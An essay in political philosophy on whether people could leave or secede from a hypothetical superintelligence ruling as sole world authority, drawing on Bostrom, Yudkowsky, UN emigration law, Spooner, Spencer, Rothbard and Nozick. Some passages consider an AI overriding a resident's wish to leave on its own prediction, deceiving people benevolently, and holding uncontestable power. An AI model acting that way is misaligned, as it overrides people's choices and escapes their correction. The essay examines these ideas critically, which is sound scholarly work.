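# Individual Exit and Group Secession from a Superintelligence's Jurisdiction

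## What it means to leave a superintelligence's jurisdiction

If a superintelligence governed the whole world, could people who did not want its rule live outside it, and would anyone have a right to? These questions extend older ones in political philosophy. Philosophers have argued at length about when part of a country may break away, human rights law gives each person a right to leave a country, and individualist anarchists claim that one person may quit a government without moving house. Most of this thinking assumed a world of many governments, where whoever leaves one can join another or found a new one. That assumption fails under a single world ruler, so it helps to specify what such rule would consist of and what a person does when she leaves it.

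### The ruler

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every intellectual task. It remains hypothetical, as *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality that uses almost the same definition, acknowledges. There is no agreed threshold for its arrival, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence, which would match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks; a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The word also has a second, confusing use. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new label covers the same systems,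 including ordinary chatbots, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains.

A sole world authority, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton", is a single decision-maker with final say over the whole world and no outside rival. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, writes that it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. He counts the absence of anything outside a singleton among its dangers. When an ordinary state goes bad, some of its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, and a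 better-run society elsewhere can serve as a model for reform, but none of these remedies would be available under a bad singleton.

An idealized-values target is an instruction to an AI to act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes such a target for humankind as a whole and illustrates the basic idea with Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, and argues that giving Fred box A does not really help him.

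When a resident asks to leave, an AI that follows the target will act on its own prediction that she would prefer to stay if she knew more. Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend should defer if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, since people extrapolate badly and like to meddle, but that an AI calls for different precautions. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, raises a related objection, that an AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity approves of some benevolent deception. The same objection applies to confinement. Idealization also might not bring everyone to the same view. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint, and if there is no such endpoint, some residents might still want to leave after any amount of further reflection.

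The wish to leave does not depend on bad government either. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a deliberately mild case, in which a superintelligent authority has a narrow mandate and human institutions keep every other power and can suspend or dissolve it. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, and still finds structural failures on four of six tests of good governance. Better institutional design might deal with two of them, a mandate that keeps expanding and fragility under stress. Rost thinks the other two go deeper, because citizens could not follow the reasoning that justifies the AI's decisions and would have no effective way to contest a ruler that permanently outclasses them. The worry about contestation rests on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone has an uncontrolled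 capacity to interfere with her, even if they are kind and never use it. Rost's arrangement leaves ordinary governments standing, and the complaint is presumably stronger against a sole world authority that does not.

Jurisdiction is the authority to make and enforce rules over certain persons or a certain territory. Traffic law attaches to territory and binds anyone driving on the road, whatever their nationality. Some tax law attaches to persons, which is why Americans abroad still file returns in the United States. States use both methods, and a superintelligence could too. Of the two powers that Bostrom mentions, territorial allocation concerns land, while taxation could attach to either land or persons. The distinction has no practical effect while the authority governs everyone everywhere, but it matters when someone tries to leave. If rule attaches only to land, she escapes it by moving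 somewhere exempt and falls under it again when she returns. If rule attaches to persons, she remains under it wherever she goes, even off Earth, until her membership ends.

### Four ways of leaving

People use "leaving" for at least four acts, which differ in what has to move and in what comes to an end.

| Act | Does the leaver move? | Does the boundary move? | What ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
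| Emigration | Yes | No | Rule over her as someone present in the territory |
| Renunciation of membership | Not necessarily | No | Her status as a member, with the duties attached to it |
| Withdrawal in place | No | Disputed | Her whole political relation to the government |
| Secession | No | Yes | Rule over a territory and its inhabitants |

The philosopher Allen Buchanan contrasted emigration and secession with revolution in a 1991 book on secession. As Tomasi reports the contrast in *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, the revolutionary wants to overthrow the government or force very basic changes in it. The emigrant challenges only the government's control of exit from the territory. The secessionist does not deny the government's authority in general, only its authority over her, her group and the land they occupy. She leaves by redrawing the boundary,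 without moving. Secession therefore always involves a claim to territory, which emigration never does. That makes secession much harder to justify, because the secessionist takes land that others may also have a claim to, along with any neighbours who live on it.

Under a sole world authority each act changes character. Emigration needs a destination, and there is none unless the authority sets one aside or somebody gets beyond its reach in space. Renunciation of membership normally means exchanging one nationality for another. Here there is no other nationality to take up, and a person who renounced would go on living on governed land, bound by its rules much as a foreign resident is now. (Some writers use the word more widely. An essay from the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, treats secession as one form that the renunciation of allegiance can take and the overthrow of a government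 as another. Keeping the acts apart is more useful here, since a person can give up membership without claiming an inch of ground.)

Someone with nowhere to go might withdraw in place, ending the political relation while staying in her house. What this changes depends on whether the authority's rules still apply there. If they still apply to anyone in her house, she has done little more than renounce membership. If they don't, she has taken territory out of the jurisdiction, and her act is hard to distinguish from a very small secession. Buchanan reserves "secessionist" for groups and calls people who claim such a right singly "individual independents".

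Where a superintelligence's jurisdiction has no neighbouring state, secession would keep its meaning but lose most of its varieties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* distinguishes classic secession, in which a group founds a new state on part of the old one's territory, from irredentist secession, in which the group joins its land to a neighbouring state. Only the classic kind would be possible. Every new state would also be what Buchanan calls a "hole-of-the-donut" case, surrounded by the remainder (the political order left after a secession). And the group would have to want more than a district of its own inside the existing order, because that arrangement, which Buchanan calls "local" secession, would leave the authority with the final say.

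It is also unclear whether anyone can secede from a singleton, meaning a sole world authority. Bostrom says that a world government would not count as a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. On a strict reading, one independent valley would have the same effect, so any successful secession would end the singleton. That is arguably the right result under the definition, but it can mislead, because an AI could stop making and enforcing rules in a territory and still be able to retake it in an afternoon. The people there would be outside its jurisdiction but still in its power. Pettit's complaint would still apply to them, since they would be free of interference only as long as the AI chose not to interfere.

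### A valley of 1,000 adults

Suppose a superintelligence is the sole world authority, and in a valley of 1,000 adults, 620 vote to leave its jurisdiction and 380 vote to stay. The split differs between the valley's districts. One of the 620 wants to leave alone. She will go even if the valley stays, and if the valley leaves, she does not want to belong to its new government either. The AI governs competently, and nobody in the valley has suffered any special injustice.

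If the AI agreed to let the valley go, the two would have little to argue about with each other. Norway, for example, left Sweden by negotiation in 1905. Philosophers focus mostly on unilateral secession, in which a group leaves without the state's consent or constitutional sanction. In those cases, it matters a great deal what kind of right the group has.

The 620 might have only a permission to leave, in which case they would do nothing wrong by going, but the authority would also do nothing wrong by closing the road. A claim-right includes the permission and adds a duty on others not to interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that writers on secession rarely draw this distinction, and that when they appeal to intuitions about imaginary cases, it is often unclear which of the two the intuition supports. The warning applies to the valley, since someone who thinks "surely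 they may go" could mean either.

A bare permission to leave is worth something against an ordinary state, because a determined group can try to leave and sometimes succeeds. But a sole world authority can, by definition, prevent any threat to its supremacy, so if the 620 have only a permission, they can leave only if the AI lets them. The claim-right therefore matters more, and the corresponding duty falls mainly on a single agent, the AI. Because a moral duty does not enforce itself, people would in practice have to instruct the AI to respect the right before it governs. There may be little they can do about it afterwards.

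Such a right would hardly be absolute. An absolute right to secede would oblige everyone else to permit secession whatever followed, including war and human rights abuses, so the encyclopedia entry rejects it as implausible. A pro tanto right has real weight but can be outweighed. Suppose the valley contains the headwaters of a river that supplies a city of two million people, and some of the 620 plan to dam it. They still have a claim, but the city's need for water may defeat it. Short of something like that, whoever wants to refuse bears the burden of naming a consideration that overrides the claim. A theory of secession must therefore explain both what gives a group a serious claim and, in enough detail to settle cases, what defeats it.

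Vagueness would be especially harmful here. When a human government announces that a secession would be too dangerous, outsiders can check its figures. But if the AI announces that the valley's independence would, by some long chain of effects, cause a hundred thousand deaths, the residents may face Rost's problem of incomprehensible reasons and be unable to tell a good reason from a pretext or an honest mistake. If the AI is the only competent judge of a pro tanto right held against it, that right could turn out to be outweighed every time. This is a reason to write down the defeating conditions in advance, in terms that residents can check.

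This leaves open who holds the right to leave a superintelligence's jurisdiction. The holder, called the unit of exit, might be a person, a household, a community, a people or a regional majority. If it is the regional majority, the 620 can take the whole valley out, and the 380 become dissenters, people whom a group's decision places under a government they did not choose. Had the vote gone the other way, those who wanted to leave would have been the dissenters. If the unit is the single person, the one resident who wants to go alone has as good a claim as the 620 have together, and the purpose of their vote becomes unclear.

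## The individual right to leave a country

International law already gives individuals a right to leave a country, so the valley resident who wants to go alone has one advantage over the 620 who want to take the valley with them. As Sam points out in *Emigration, Secession, and the Structure of International Taxation* (2023), anyone may leave any country for almost any reason, while a group may secede without the state's agreement only if a foreign power had unjustly colonized its territory.

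### From Article 13 to General Comment 27

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Article 13(1) covers freedom of movement and residence "within the borders of each State". Article 13(2) gives everyone "the right to leave any country, including his own", and to return to their country. The Declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard it as binding. Sam reports a common argument that it is binding because it spells out the rights that states promised to promote when they signed the UN Charter.

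Under Article 12(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty, everyone is "free to leave any country, including his own". Article 12(3) lets a state restrict this right if the restriction is set by law, is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others, and is consistent with the other rights in the Covenant. Article 12(4) forbids states to arbitrarily deprive anyone of the right to enter his own country.

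Much of the detail comes from the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant. Its *CCPR General Comment No. 27* (1999) explains that nobody has to give a purpose for leaving or say how long she will be away, so the right covers both holidays and permanent emigration. Foreigners have the right too. Even someone being lawfully expelled may choose where to go, if that country agrees to admit her.

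The right to leave also includes a right to travel documents, because a person without a passport usually can't cross a border. The state of nationality normally has to issue the passport, so an emigrant can have claims against both the state she is in and her state of nationality. Uruguay once argued that the Committee could not hear a complaint from a citizen to whom it had refused a passport. The Committee replied that he was subject to Uruguay's jurisdiction for the purpose of issuing passports. This was jurisdiction over a person rather than over territory, and it allowed the Committee to hear his complaint.

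The Committee reads the exceptions narrowly. Its general test is that "the relation between right and restriction, between norm and exception, must not be reversed". A restriction must be the least intrusive measure that would achieve its purpose and proportionate to the interest it protects. The law must use precise criteria and may not give officials unfettered discretion. Officials must decide quickly and give reasons. A state may not stop someone from leaving merely because she holds state secrets. The Committee also objects to many less direct obstacles, including excessive passport fees, demands for a supporting statement from an employer, the expulsion of an applicant's children from school, and rules requiring a woman to have a man's consent.

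This is a fairly good model for a pro tanto right written down in advance, but it depends on outsiders who can check what a state is doing. States report to the Committee, which found that they had often failed to show that their restrictions met the conditions. Under a superintelligence with the same rules, residents could easily tell whether it had demanded a reason for leaving, withheld papers or punished somebody's children, but not whether a restriction was the least intrusive one available.

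### What the emigrant leaves behind

The right to leave covers only the person who leaves. If the resident walks out of the valley, her house, her land and her neighbours remain in the jurisdiction, including any neighbours who wanted her to stay and vote with them. The state loses a resident but keeps its territory, which helps explain why states tolerate a broad right to emigrate.

An emigrant may not escape all of her government's claims on her. Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, points out that most emigrants remain citizens of the country they left, and that some of their duties may survive the move, such as the duty of Americans abroad to file US tax returns.

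Philosophers disagree about how much emigrants still owe their home country. Anna Stilz argues that states should generally not physically stop people from leaving, but may keep taxing their worldwide income so that nobody can escape obligations to compatriots by moving. Gillian Brock would sometimes allow poor but legitimate states to moderately restrict departure, to limit the "brain drain" of doctors and other skilled people they trained. Michael Blake thinks such restrictions place too much of the burden of fixing poverty on the people who want to leave, and he puts the right to leave on a par with freedom of conscience. Sam takes a position between Brock's and Blake's, holding that a home country that respects human rights could tax its emigrants to recover great losses it unjustly suffered from their departure, and could restrict emigration only if the tax proved unworkable or inadequate.

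It is hard to find a stable position on what emigrants owe the compatriots they leave. Crooked Timber's *Expatriation and duties to compatriots* (2016) considers a tax exile who becomes a citizen of a poorer country. Most people feel that he has dodged his obligations. But his money may greatly help the worst-off people there, who are now his compatriots, and human rights law protects the right to change nationality as firmly as the right to leave.

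Most of these arguments for conditions assume that the state needs what the emigrant takes away, which looks doubtful under a superintelligence. If an AI can provide medicine and teaching better than any human professional, a doctor's former neighbours lose little when she leaves, and the AI presumably doesn't need her taxes. A sole world authority that wanted to keep people in would have to rely on other grounds, such as security.

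### Leaving without anywhere to enter

The Human Rights Committee says that an expelled foreigner may choose her destination "subject to the agreement of that State". This condition greatly limits the right, because states must let people out but, with exceptions such as returning citizens, have no general duty to let people in. *The Flying Dutchman Dichotomy*, an article in the Penn State International Law Review, notes that no law guarantees a traveller a welcoming destination, and that conceivably no nation would admit her. She would then be unable to leave even if her own government fully respected her right to do so.

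Macklin (2024), in *Exit Rights, Seamless Borders and the New Carceral State*, argues that the right to leave is quietly eroding because exit restrictions in countries of origin or transit have become a tool of migration control for European Union states. A country that doesn't want to receive people can benefit when another country stops them from leaving.

Christopher Heath Wellman gives the best-known defence of a right to leave a country without a matching right to enter another, and he bases it on freedom of association. A state may not force a citizen to remain a citizen, just as a husband may not force his wife to stay married. But nobody has to accept a marriage proposal either, so the citizens of a state may together refuse a newcomer. Phillip Cole, who argued the other side in a book he wrote with Wellman, thinks it inconsistent to assert a fundamental human right to emigrate but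 deny one to immigrate. In *Justice in migration*, Ypi (2008) also calls for consistency, and she holds that the right to leave is itself conditional. Consistency alone doesn't settle much, since a state could achieve it by allowing entry or by partly restricting exit.

Sharp, building on Sarah Fine's criticism of Wellman, makes a different objection that I think matters more for the valley. Freedom of association concerns membership, not leaving a territory. It may explain why a prisoner can quit the prison's book club, but not why he can leave the prison. On Wellman's argument, a state could apparently ban emigration as long as it let people renounce their membership and live alone in the wilderness, as Thoreau did. A superintelligence could make the same offer, and people who accepted it would still be subject to its rules.

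Sharp also argues that, on Wellman's own premises, the right to leave gets weaker as other states close their borders, which they are entitled to do. Wellman believes that people have duties to rescue others from peril, and that they can fulfill these duties adequately only by obeying the laws of a legitimate state. If no other state will take someone in, she can fulfill them only at home, so her own state could justify keeping her there.

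Sharp's alternative starts from social equality. People have a complaint against standing in entrenched relations of inferiority, and living under a government is one such relation, because officials have far more power than the people they govern. Democracy reduces this inequality but doesn't remove it, and being able to leave reduces it further. Sharp cites the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who remarks that if a person can quit a slave "contract" whenever he likes, it's unclear in what sense he is a slave. On this account, a merely formal right to leave does very little, since what matters is whether people can actually escape the government's power.

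Sharp thinks that states together owe each person at least one decent country that she can enter. An option to move to North Korea would not be enough. A state might reply that in refusing a migrant, it merely fails to do her a favour. Sharp compares states that return migrants to the third parties who returned fugitives to slaveholders and so helped to maintain the slaveholders' power. The comparison is contentious, but Sharp's weaker claim, that states knowingly help to keep people in unequal relations when they shut off the exits, seems sufficient. The duty is still weak in practice because it belongs to states collectively. Until they set up a system for sharing it out, a migrant who is turned away cannot hold any particular state to it.

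### Giving up a nationality

Article 15 of the Declaration gives everyone the right to a nationality and forbids states to take it away arbitrarily or deny people the right to change it. The word "change" suggests that a person ends up with another nationality. Under the 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness, a state that permits renunciation must generally not let a person lose her nationality unless she has or acquires another. The treaty makes an exception where this rule would conflict with the Declaration's articles on leaving a country and on asylum. The 1997 European Convention on Nationality also bars people from renouncing their nationality if this would leave them stateless, and it allows states to limit renunciation to nationals who live abroad.

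Harbers and Steele (2023), in *Permanent Membership*, counted 38 states, about one in five, that prevent people from renouncing their citizenship, either by law or through administrative obstruction. Seventeen are democracies and 21 are autocracies. Democracies are more likely to have a formal ban, while autocracies also use arbitrary procedures or fail to process requests.

The United States is unusual in accepting a renunciation from someone who has no other nationality, though she must go abroad first. According to IMI Daily's *How to Break Up With Your Country*, the procedure typically involves two interviews at an embassy or consulate and an oath before a consular officer.

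Garry Davis's case shows what can happen when someone renounces their only nationality. Davis, who had flown B-17 bombers, gave up his American citizenship in Paris in 1948 to protest militarism and support a world government. This left him stateless in France, without a national passport. That September he camped at the Palais de Chaillot, which France had made temporary international territory for a session of the UN General Assembly, reasoning that he would then be outside France. The police removed him. In November he interrupted the Assembly to call for a world government. He later issued "world passports", which few governments honoured. When he flew to Washington on one in 1977, American officials treated him as an alien without a visa, a decision that a federal court upheld in 1979. He remained in the country anyway, and died in Vermont in 2013.

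Renunciation ended Davis's duties as an American citizen and also his secure right to enter the United States, but he was still subject to the laws of whatever state he was in. It also made it harder for him to emigrate. If the right to leave includes a right to a passport, which the state of nationality normally issues, a stateless person has no government that would ordinarily have to provide one. The Human Rights Committee later interpreted the right to enter "his own country" broadly, so that it can cover people who have special ties to a country but not its nationality. That might have helped Davis to return, although the Committee's examples concern people who lost their nationality through a state's action, and he gave his up.

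Erez (2025), in *Citizenship Renunciation without Emigration*, argues that people should be able to renounce their citizenship without leaving the country. Liberal democracies let foreigners who have lived there for years choose whether to become citizens. If they may stay permanently as non-citizens, it is hard to see why citizens should not be allowed to become non-citizen residents too. Erez answers the worry that this leads to anarchy by separating the duties of a citizen from those of a member of society. People who renounce must still obey the law and pay taxes, as foreign residents do. They give up diplomatic protection and the secure right to return after travelling, and the state no longer acts in their name. Erez explicitly distinguishes this from one-person secession. He sets aside people who would become stateless, and finds it hard to accept that they should have the right as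 well.

### Moving within a single jurisdiction

Suppose the superintelligence's jurisdiction covers the whole Earth. Even if it fully complied with General Comment 27, issuing the resident's papers the same day and asking no questions, she would have no other country to go to. In practice, she would have only the freedom in Article 13(1) to move around and choose a home within a state's borders, which would now enclose the planet.

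That freedom could be worth a lot. Local customs and local majorities would presumably still differ, and Sharp notes that some status hierarchies are local too, so a person can escape a caste system or a particular form of racism by moving away. With no borders to stop her, the resident could move to more places than almost anyone can today. If the right to leave a country were valuable only because people benefit from being able to move, she would have gained from world government and lost nothing.

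Sharp challenges this with a thought experiment in which Canada justly annexes the United States and then prohibits emigration from the enlarged country. Canadians would have far more room to move than before. Yet the ban seems, in one respect, no less objectionable than a ban on leaving the old Canada, because people have an interest in being able to get away from a particular government, whatever the size of its territory. The same argument applies if Canada annexes every country, although the ban would then be unnecessary because there would be nowhere else to go.

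A defender of the AI might answer that people already cannot escape government, since an emigrant only exchanges one state for another. Sharp replies that being stuck with one particular ruler is worse than having to live under some ruler or other, that a credible threat to leave gives people bargaining power, and that some states subordinate their people much less than others. Those replies all require a second government. Sharp also argues that a person has a complaint against whoever holds power over her even if every alternative is just as bad, and this argument still applies under a sole world authority. She could complain that the AI rules her, but she could no longer remedy the complaint by emigrating. Nor could the AI treat her staying as consent, since even the Lockean theory of tacit consent through residence requires that a person be free to leave. Sharp counts all this as some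 reason to prefer a world of states to a world state, but allows that the benefits of a world state might outweigh it.

A person under a single world government couldn't renounce her nationality either. She couldn't go abroad to do it, so she would need the kind of renunciation Erez defends, which takes place inside the country. The rules against statelessness would forbid that, because she would have no second nationality to acquire. States adopted those rules to protect people from having no government that answers for them, but under a single government the rules would make membership permanent. Some treaties have let people choose their nationality when land changes hands, but that choice requires two governments. The right to remain in one's own country would probably survive best. The Human Rights Committee extends it to people whose country has been absorbed into another and who are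 denied the new nationality, and the AI could honour it by not deporting anyone.

She could leave the jurisdiction by emigrating only if there were territory outside it that she was guaranteed entry to. Sharp divides the duty to provide a decent destination among many states, but here it would fall on the AI, as the only party with land to give up. Otherwise, she would depend on a group seceding first, perhaps on condition that it respects its own members' Article 13 rights, and agreeing to admit her. If no group admits her and the AI sets no land aside, she could claim an exemption only for the house she already lives in.

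## The claim that one person may withdraw without moving

Individualist anarchists hold that a valley resident who has no other country to go to could stay in her house and end her political relation to the AI, without the agreement of the 620 or anyone else. The classic arguments come from two nineteenth-century writers, the American abolitionist Lysander Spooner and the English philosopher Herbert Spencer. Spooner argued that a government has no authority over people who have not agreed to it. Spencer argued that someone who stops paying a government and stops using its services wrongs nobody.

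### Spooner on consent

Spooner's *No Treason* (1867) is a pamphlet about the American Civil War. Spooner opposed slavery, but he thought the North had fought instead for an indefensible principle, that a government may rightly force people to submit to it. Americans had claimed since 1776 that their government rested on consent, and he asked what that claim committed them to.

Spooner argued that consent can't mean the consent of the strongest party, because every despotism has that. Nor can it mean the consent of the majority. Two men have no more natural right to rule one man than he has to rule them, and the revolutionaries of 1776 were far outnumbered by the people who claimed to rule them. Counting a majority also requires a defined group of people to count, and Spooner asked how millions of strangers had become one nation. The same problem arises in the valley, where the 620 are a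 majority of the residents but a tiny minority of the Earth's population, and no vote can settle which population to count.

Spooner's main argument is that a government needs either the separate consent of every person it makes contribute, in taxes or in service, or the consent of no one. If it needs A's consent, it also needs B's and everyone else's, because their rights are as good as A's. If A denies that it needs B's consent, he has to admit that it doesn't need his own. Spooner then applied this to the Declaration of Independence. He argued that if its principle was sound for three million colonists, it was sound for three men, or one, and that if it was sound for people on a separate continent, it was sound for a man on a separate farm or in a separate house.

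Spooner added that the colonists could only have acted as individuals. Their legislatures held power under charters from the British Crown, and no charter authorized a legislature to release anyone from allegiance to the king. The colonists had never promised to remain subjects, so they broke no promise by withdrawing, and he thought they were no more traitors than a man who leaves his church.

The dilemma works against anyone who thinks his own consent is necessary and his neighbour's is optional. It works less well against a democrat, who also treats A and B alike by saying that everyone's consent counts equally in a vote and nobody's is necessary. Spooner would answer that a person who votes no and loses has refused, so having an equal vote is not the same as consenting. He seems right about that. But the democrat can then defend majority rule as a fair way to settle disagreements, without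 appealing to consent. Spooner would count this as a large concession, since it abandons what Americans said in 1776, but he has no further argument here against someone willing to make it.

In *No Treason, Vol. VI* (1870), Spooner asked whether the Americans of his day had consented. He argued that the Constitution could bind people only as a contract, and that the people who made it were dead and could not have bound their descendants. A man who says he is building a house for himself and his posterity doesn't oblige his grandchildren to live in it. The living could have bound themselves only by voting or by paying taxes.

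Spooner gave ten reasons why voting doesn't show consent. He guessed that the law let about one-sixth of the population vote and that about two-thirds of those usually did, or one person in nine. Universal suffrage has weakened the reasons that rest on numbers, but the others don't depend on who can vote. He thought a vote pledged the voter only for the term of the office being filled. Someone under a government he can't resist may vote in self-defence, to stop other people from using the ballot against him, much as a man forced into a battle may shoot to save his own life. And because the ballot is secret, nobody can prove which individuals supported the government. Paying taxes is even weaker evidence of consent, since people pay under threat. Spooner thought a highwayman was better than the government, because a highwayman doesn't claim to be protecting his victim or follow him down the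 road giving orders.

Spooner judged consent to government by the standards of ordinary contract law. The law of his day required people to write down and sign most important contracts, and a signed contract bound nobody until the signer delivered it. Careful people got even a five- or ten-dollar debt in writing. Nobody had signed the Constitution in this way, so no court would accept it as proof of a five-dollar debt, yet officials relied on it to dispose of the property and lives of millions. Spooner proposed that people who liked the Constitution sign it, make laws for one another and leave everyone else in peace.

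A superintelligence could probably overcome the usual objection that no large country could run this way. It could explain the terms to each adult in her own language, collect billions of signatures and keep track of every refusal. But a signature from someone with no alternative is open to Spooner's own objection to treating votes as consent, which was that people may vote only in self-defence. Spooner also ruled out presuming a person's consent when she has not given it, so an AI with an idealized-values target could not replace her signature with a prediction that she would agree.

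### Spencer's outlaw

Herbert Spencer's *The Right to Ignore the State* first appeared in 1850 as a chapter of his book *Social Statics*, and the anarchist Freedom Press reprinted it as a pamphlet in 1913. It starts from what he called the law of equal freedom, which lets everyone do as he wills as long as he doesn't infringe anyone else's equal freedom. Spencer inferred that a citizen may choose "voluntary outlawry", giving up the state's protection and refusing to pay for it. He argued that such a citizen is passive and so can't be an aggressor, but that the state would infringe his freedom if it took his money anyway.

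Spencer thought of government as an agent that people hire together for their safety. If A and B hire an agent and C declines, they can't make C a party to the agreement, and Spencer saw no reason why this should change when the group grows from three people to three million. C loses all claim to the agent's services and risks being mistreated, but Spencer thought C was free to accept that. Such a withdrawal goes much further than the renunciation Erez defends, since Erez's non-citizens keep obeying the law and paying their taxes.

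Spencer also mocked the idea that voting implies consent. On the usual account, a citizen consents whether he votes for the winner, votes for the loser (because he took part), or stays at home (because he made no protest). Spencer objected that this makes A's consent depend on what B says. An AI that read agreement into every answer a resident could give would be reasoning the same way as the usual account.

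He supported this with the example of religious dissent. Spencer's England largely accepted that a Protestant Nonconformist could refuse to attend the established church and object to paying for it, on the ground that he should not help spread a harmful error. Spencer asked why the same man should have to pay for a policy that he believes does harm. It is a good question, but Spencer passed over the fact that my neighbour's decision to recognize no court might affect whether I am safe in my house, which his religion rarely does.

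Spencer saw a version of this problem. In the last part of the chapter he wrote that the right becomes more practical as people become more moral, and that it would produce anarchy in a vicious community but be harmless in a completely virtuous one. He expected it to be a long time before people accepted the right even in theory.

When Spencer reissued *Social Statics* in 1892, he left the chapter out. Freedom Press inferred that he had changed his mind, and complained that he had never answered his own arguments. The Online Library of Liberty's edition of the chapter attributes the omission to his growing pessimism about the prospects for liberty. George H. Smith, in *From Optimism to Pessimism*, thinks libertarians are wrong to read it as a retreat from radicalism, because Spencer had only ever meant the right for a morally advanced society. Smith quotes Spencer's autobiography, where Spencer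 says he kept his ideal but had come to see it as far more remote. These last two explanations fit together fairly well, and neither implies that Spencer found a mistake in the argument.

Spencer thought that outlawry would be safe once people needed no policing. A superintelligence could arguably make it safe in a way he didn't consider, by policing people so well that a few outlaws could do no damage.

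### Rothbard's chain

Murray Rothbard, a twentieth-century American economist, applied the claim to territory. The Mises Institute's *Secession as a Path to Self-Determination* collects his statements of it. He observed that Canada and the United States are separate countries, and nobody complains that this leaves them in a state of anarchy. He then asked why the South may not secede from the United States, and why the same should not go for New York State, New York City, Manhattan, and each neighbourhood, block, house and person. He recognized that if each person may secede, the state has more or less ceased to exist, and people buy protection on the market like anything else.

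Anyone who wants to stop the chain partway has to give a reason, and the obvious one is that a very small territory can't govern itself. Ludwig von Mises, an economist whom Rothbard followed on this, stopped for that reason. In 1927 he wrote that the inhabitants of any territory large enough to form an independent administrative unit should have self-determination, and that every individual should have it too "if it were in any way possible". A superintelligence could presumably keep separate laws and accounts for every house on Earth. If it could, Mises's practical reason for stopping at the village would disappear, and his principle would extend the right to individuals.

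Rothbard's argument has more trouble with a sole world authority, because it begins from the observation that almost nobody insists on a single world state. A defender of the AI's rule insists on precisely that. She could run the chain in the other direction, from the absurdity of sovereign houses up through sovereign blocks and cities to sovereign nations. Whether she should depends on which end of the chain seems more certain, and Rothbard's readers mostly took the existence of separate countries for granted. (Later philosophers discuss the last link through a "modern hermit" who claims for himself whatever right groups have.)

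### Consent, free-riding and the need for a judge

Many philosophers deny that a government needs anyone's consent. John Rawls held that people have a natural duty to support just institutions that apply to them, even if they never agreed to do so. Spooner's dilemma doesn't affect this view, which accepts that no one's consent is necessary, and Spencer admitted that people who think men are made for governments can consistently deny that anyone may leave. A better reply for the anarchist is to ask why the duty ties a resident to one government in particular. The resident could support justice equally well by paying into some other decent institution, perhaps one that the 620 set up. This reply works where there are several governments, but a sole world authority is the only candidate, so the anarchist would have to argue that its rule is unjust. She could start with Rost's point that citizens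 could never effectively contest the AI's decisions.

Another complaint is that the person who withdraws keeps benefiting from order that others maintain, such as a street that her neighbours pay to keep safe. Rawls and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended a principle of fairness that seems to apply to her. Under this principle, when people restrain themselves by following the rules of a just cooperative scheme, anyone who benefits owes them similar restraint.

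Spooner answered that nobody can run up a debt by receiving protection he never asked for, any more than by receiving food or clothing he didn't want. The American philosopher Robert Nozick replied to the principle of fairness with an example in which the 364 other adults in your neighbourhood set up a public address system, and each spends one day a year playing records and telling stories over it. You have sometimes enjoyed listening, but Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up a day when your turn comes. His argument, like Spooner's, depends on the difference between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it.

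That is convincing about records and stories, but less so about safety from violence, which nearly everyone wants and which the resident would probably have paid for. Even then, it shows at most that she owes something for what she receives, not that she must obey every law the provider makes. Under a superintelligence she may not owe even that, since protecting one more house would place almost no burden on other people.

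The objection that neighbours need a common judge is harder to answer. Suppose the resident believes that the man next door has diverted her stream, and he believes it was always his. If each acts on their own judgment, they could come to blows even though neither is wicked. Spencer's outlaw has a duty to stay passive, but somebody has to decide whether diverting the stream back counts as passive. Rothbard replied that people who reject the state need not judge their own cases. They could hire competing protective agencies, and the honest agencies would suppress any that sold their services to criminals. He thought this could be stable without a monopolist. His arrangement still depends on the agencies accepting one another's verdicts, and it offers little guidance on a person who hires no agency and accepts only her own verdict.

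### Nozick's independents

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) grants the anarchist nearly all her premises. Individuals have rights that nobody may violate, including a right to punish those who wrong them, and a government has only the powers that individuals have handed over to it. He also takes seriously her objection that a private person who punishes a thief violates nobody's rights, so a state has no right to punish that person for doing it.

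Nozick tried to show that a state could nonetheless arise without violating anyone's rights. Rothbard's critique, which Mises Daily reprinted as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, lists Nozick's stages in order. People living in anarchy buy protection from private agencies, and one agency becomes dominant in its territory. It becomes an "ultraminimal state", which claims a monopoly on force but protects only its paying customers, and then a minimal state, which protects everybody.

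Nozick calls people who don't join the agency "independents", and allows that there may be only one. They live among the agency's clients and enforce their own rights, as might have happened if settlers had not driven Native Americans off their land and some Native Americans had declined to join the settlers' society. He cites Locke for the view that nobody may force a person to enter civil society. An independent is therefore in nearly the position that Spooner and Spencer claim for the individual, and Nozick must still settle what the agency may do about her.

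The protective agency could try to keep an independent at a distance. Its clients could refuse to let anyone onto their land who had not given up private punishment, and the agency's territory would then look like a slice of Swiss cheese, with independents in the holes. But an independent might have weapons that reach across the boundary, or might arrive by helicopter. Isolation is also dangerous for the independent. Nozick notes that a rich enemy could trap a person by buying all the land around him. Even someone who had bought rights of passage in advance would face the question of "exit to where?", because his enemies could always buy land further out.

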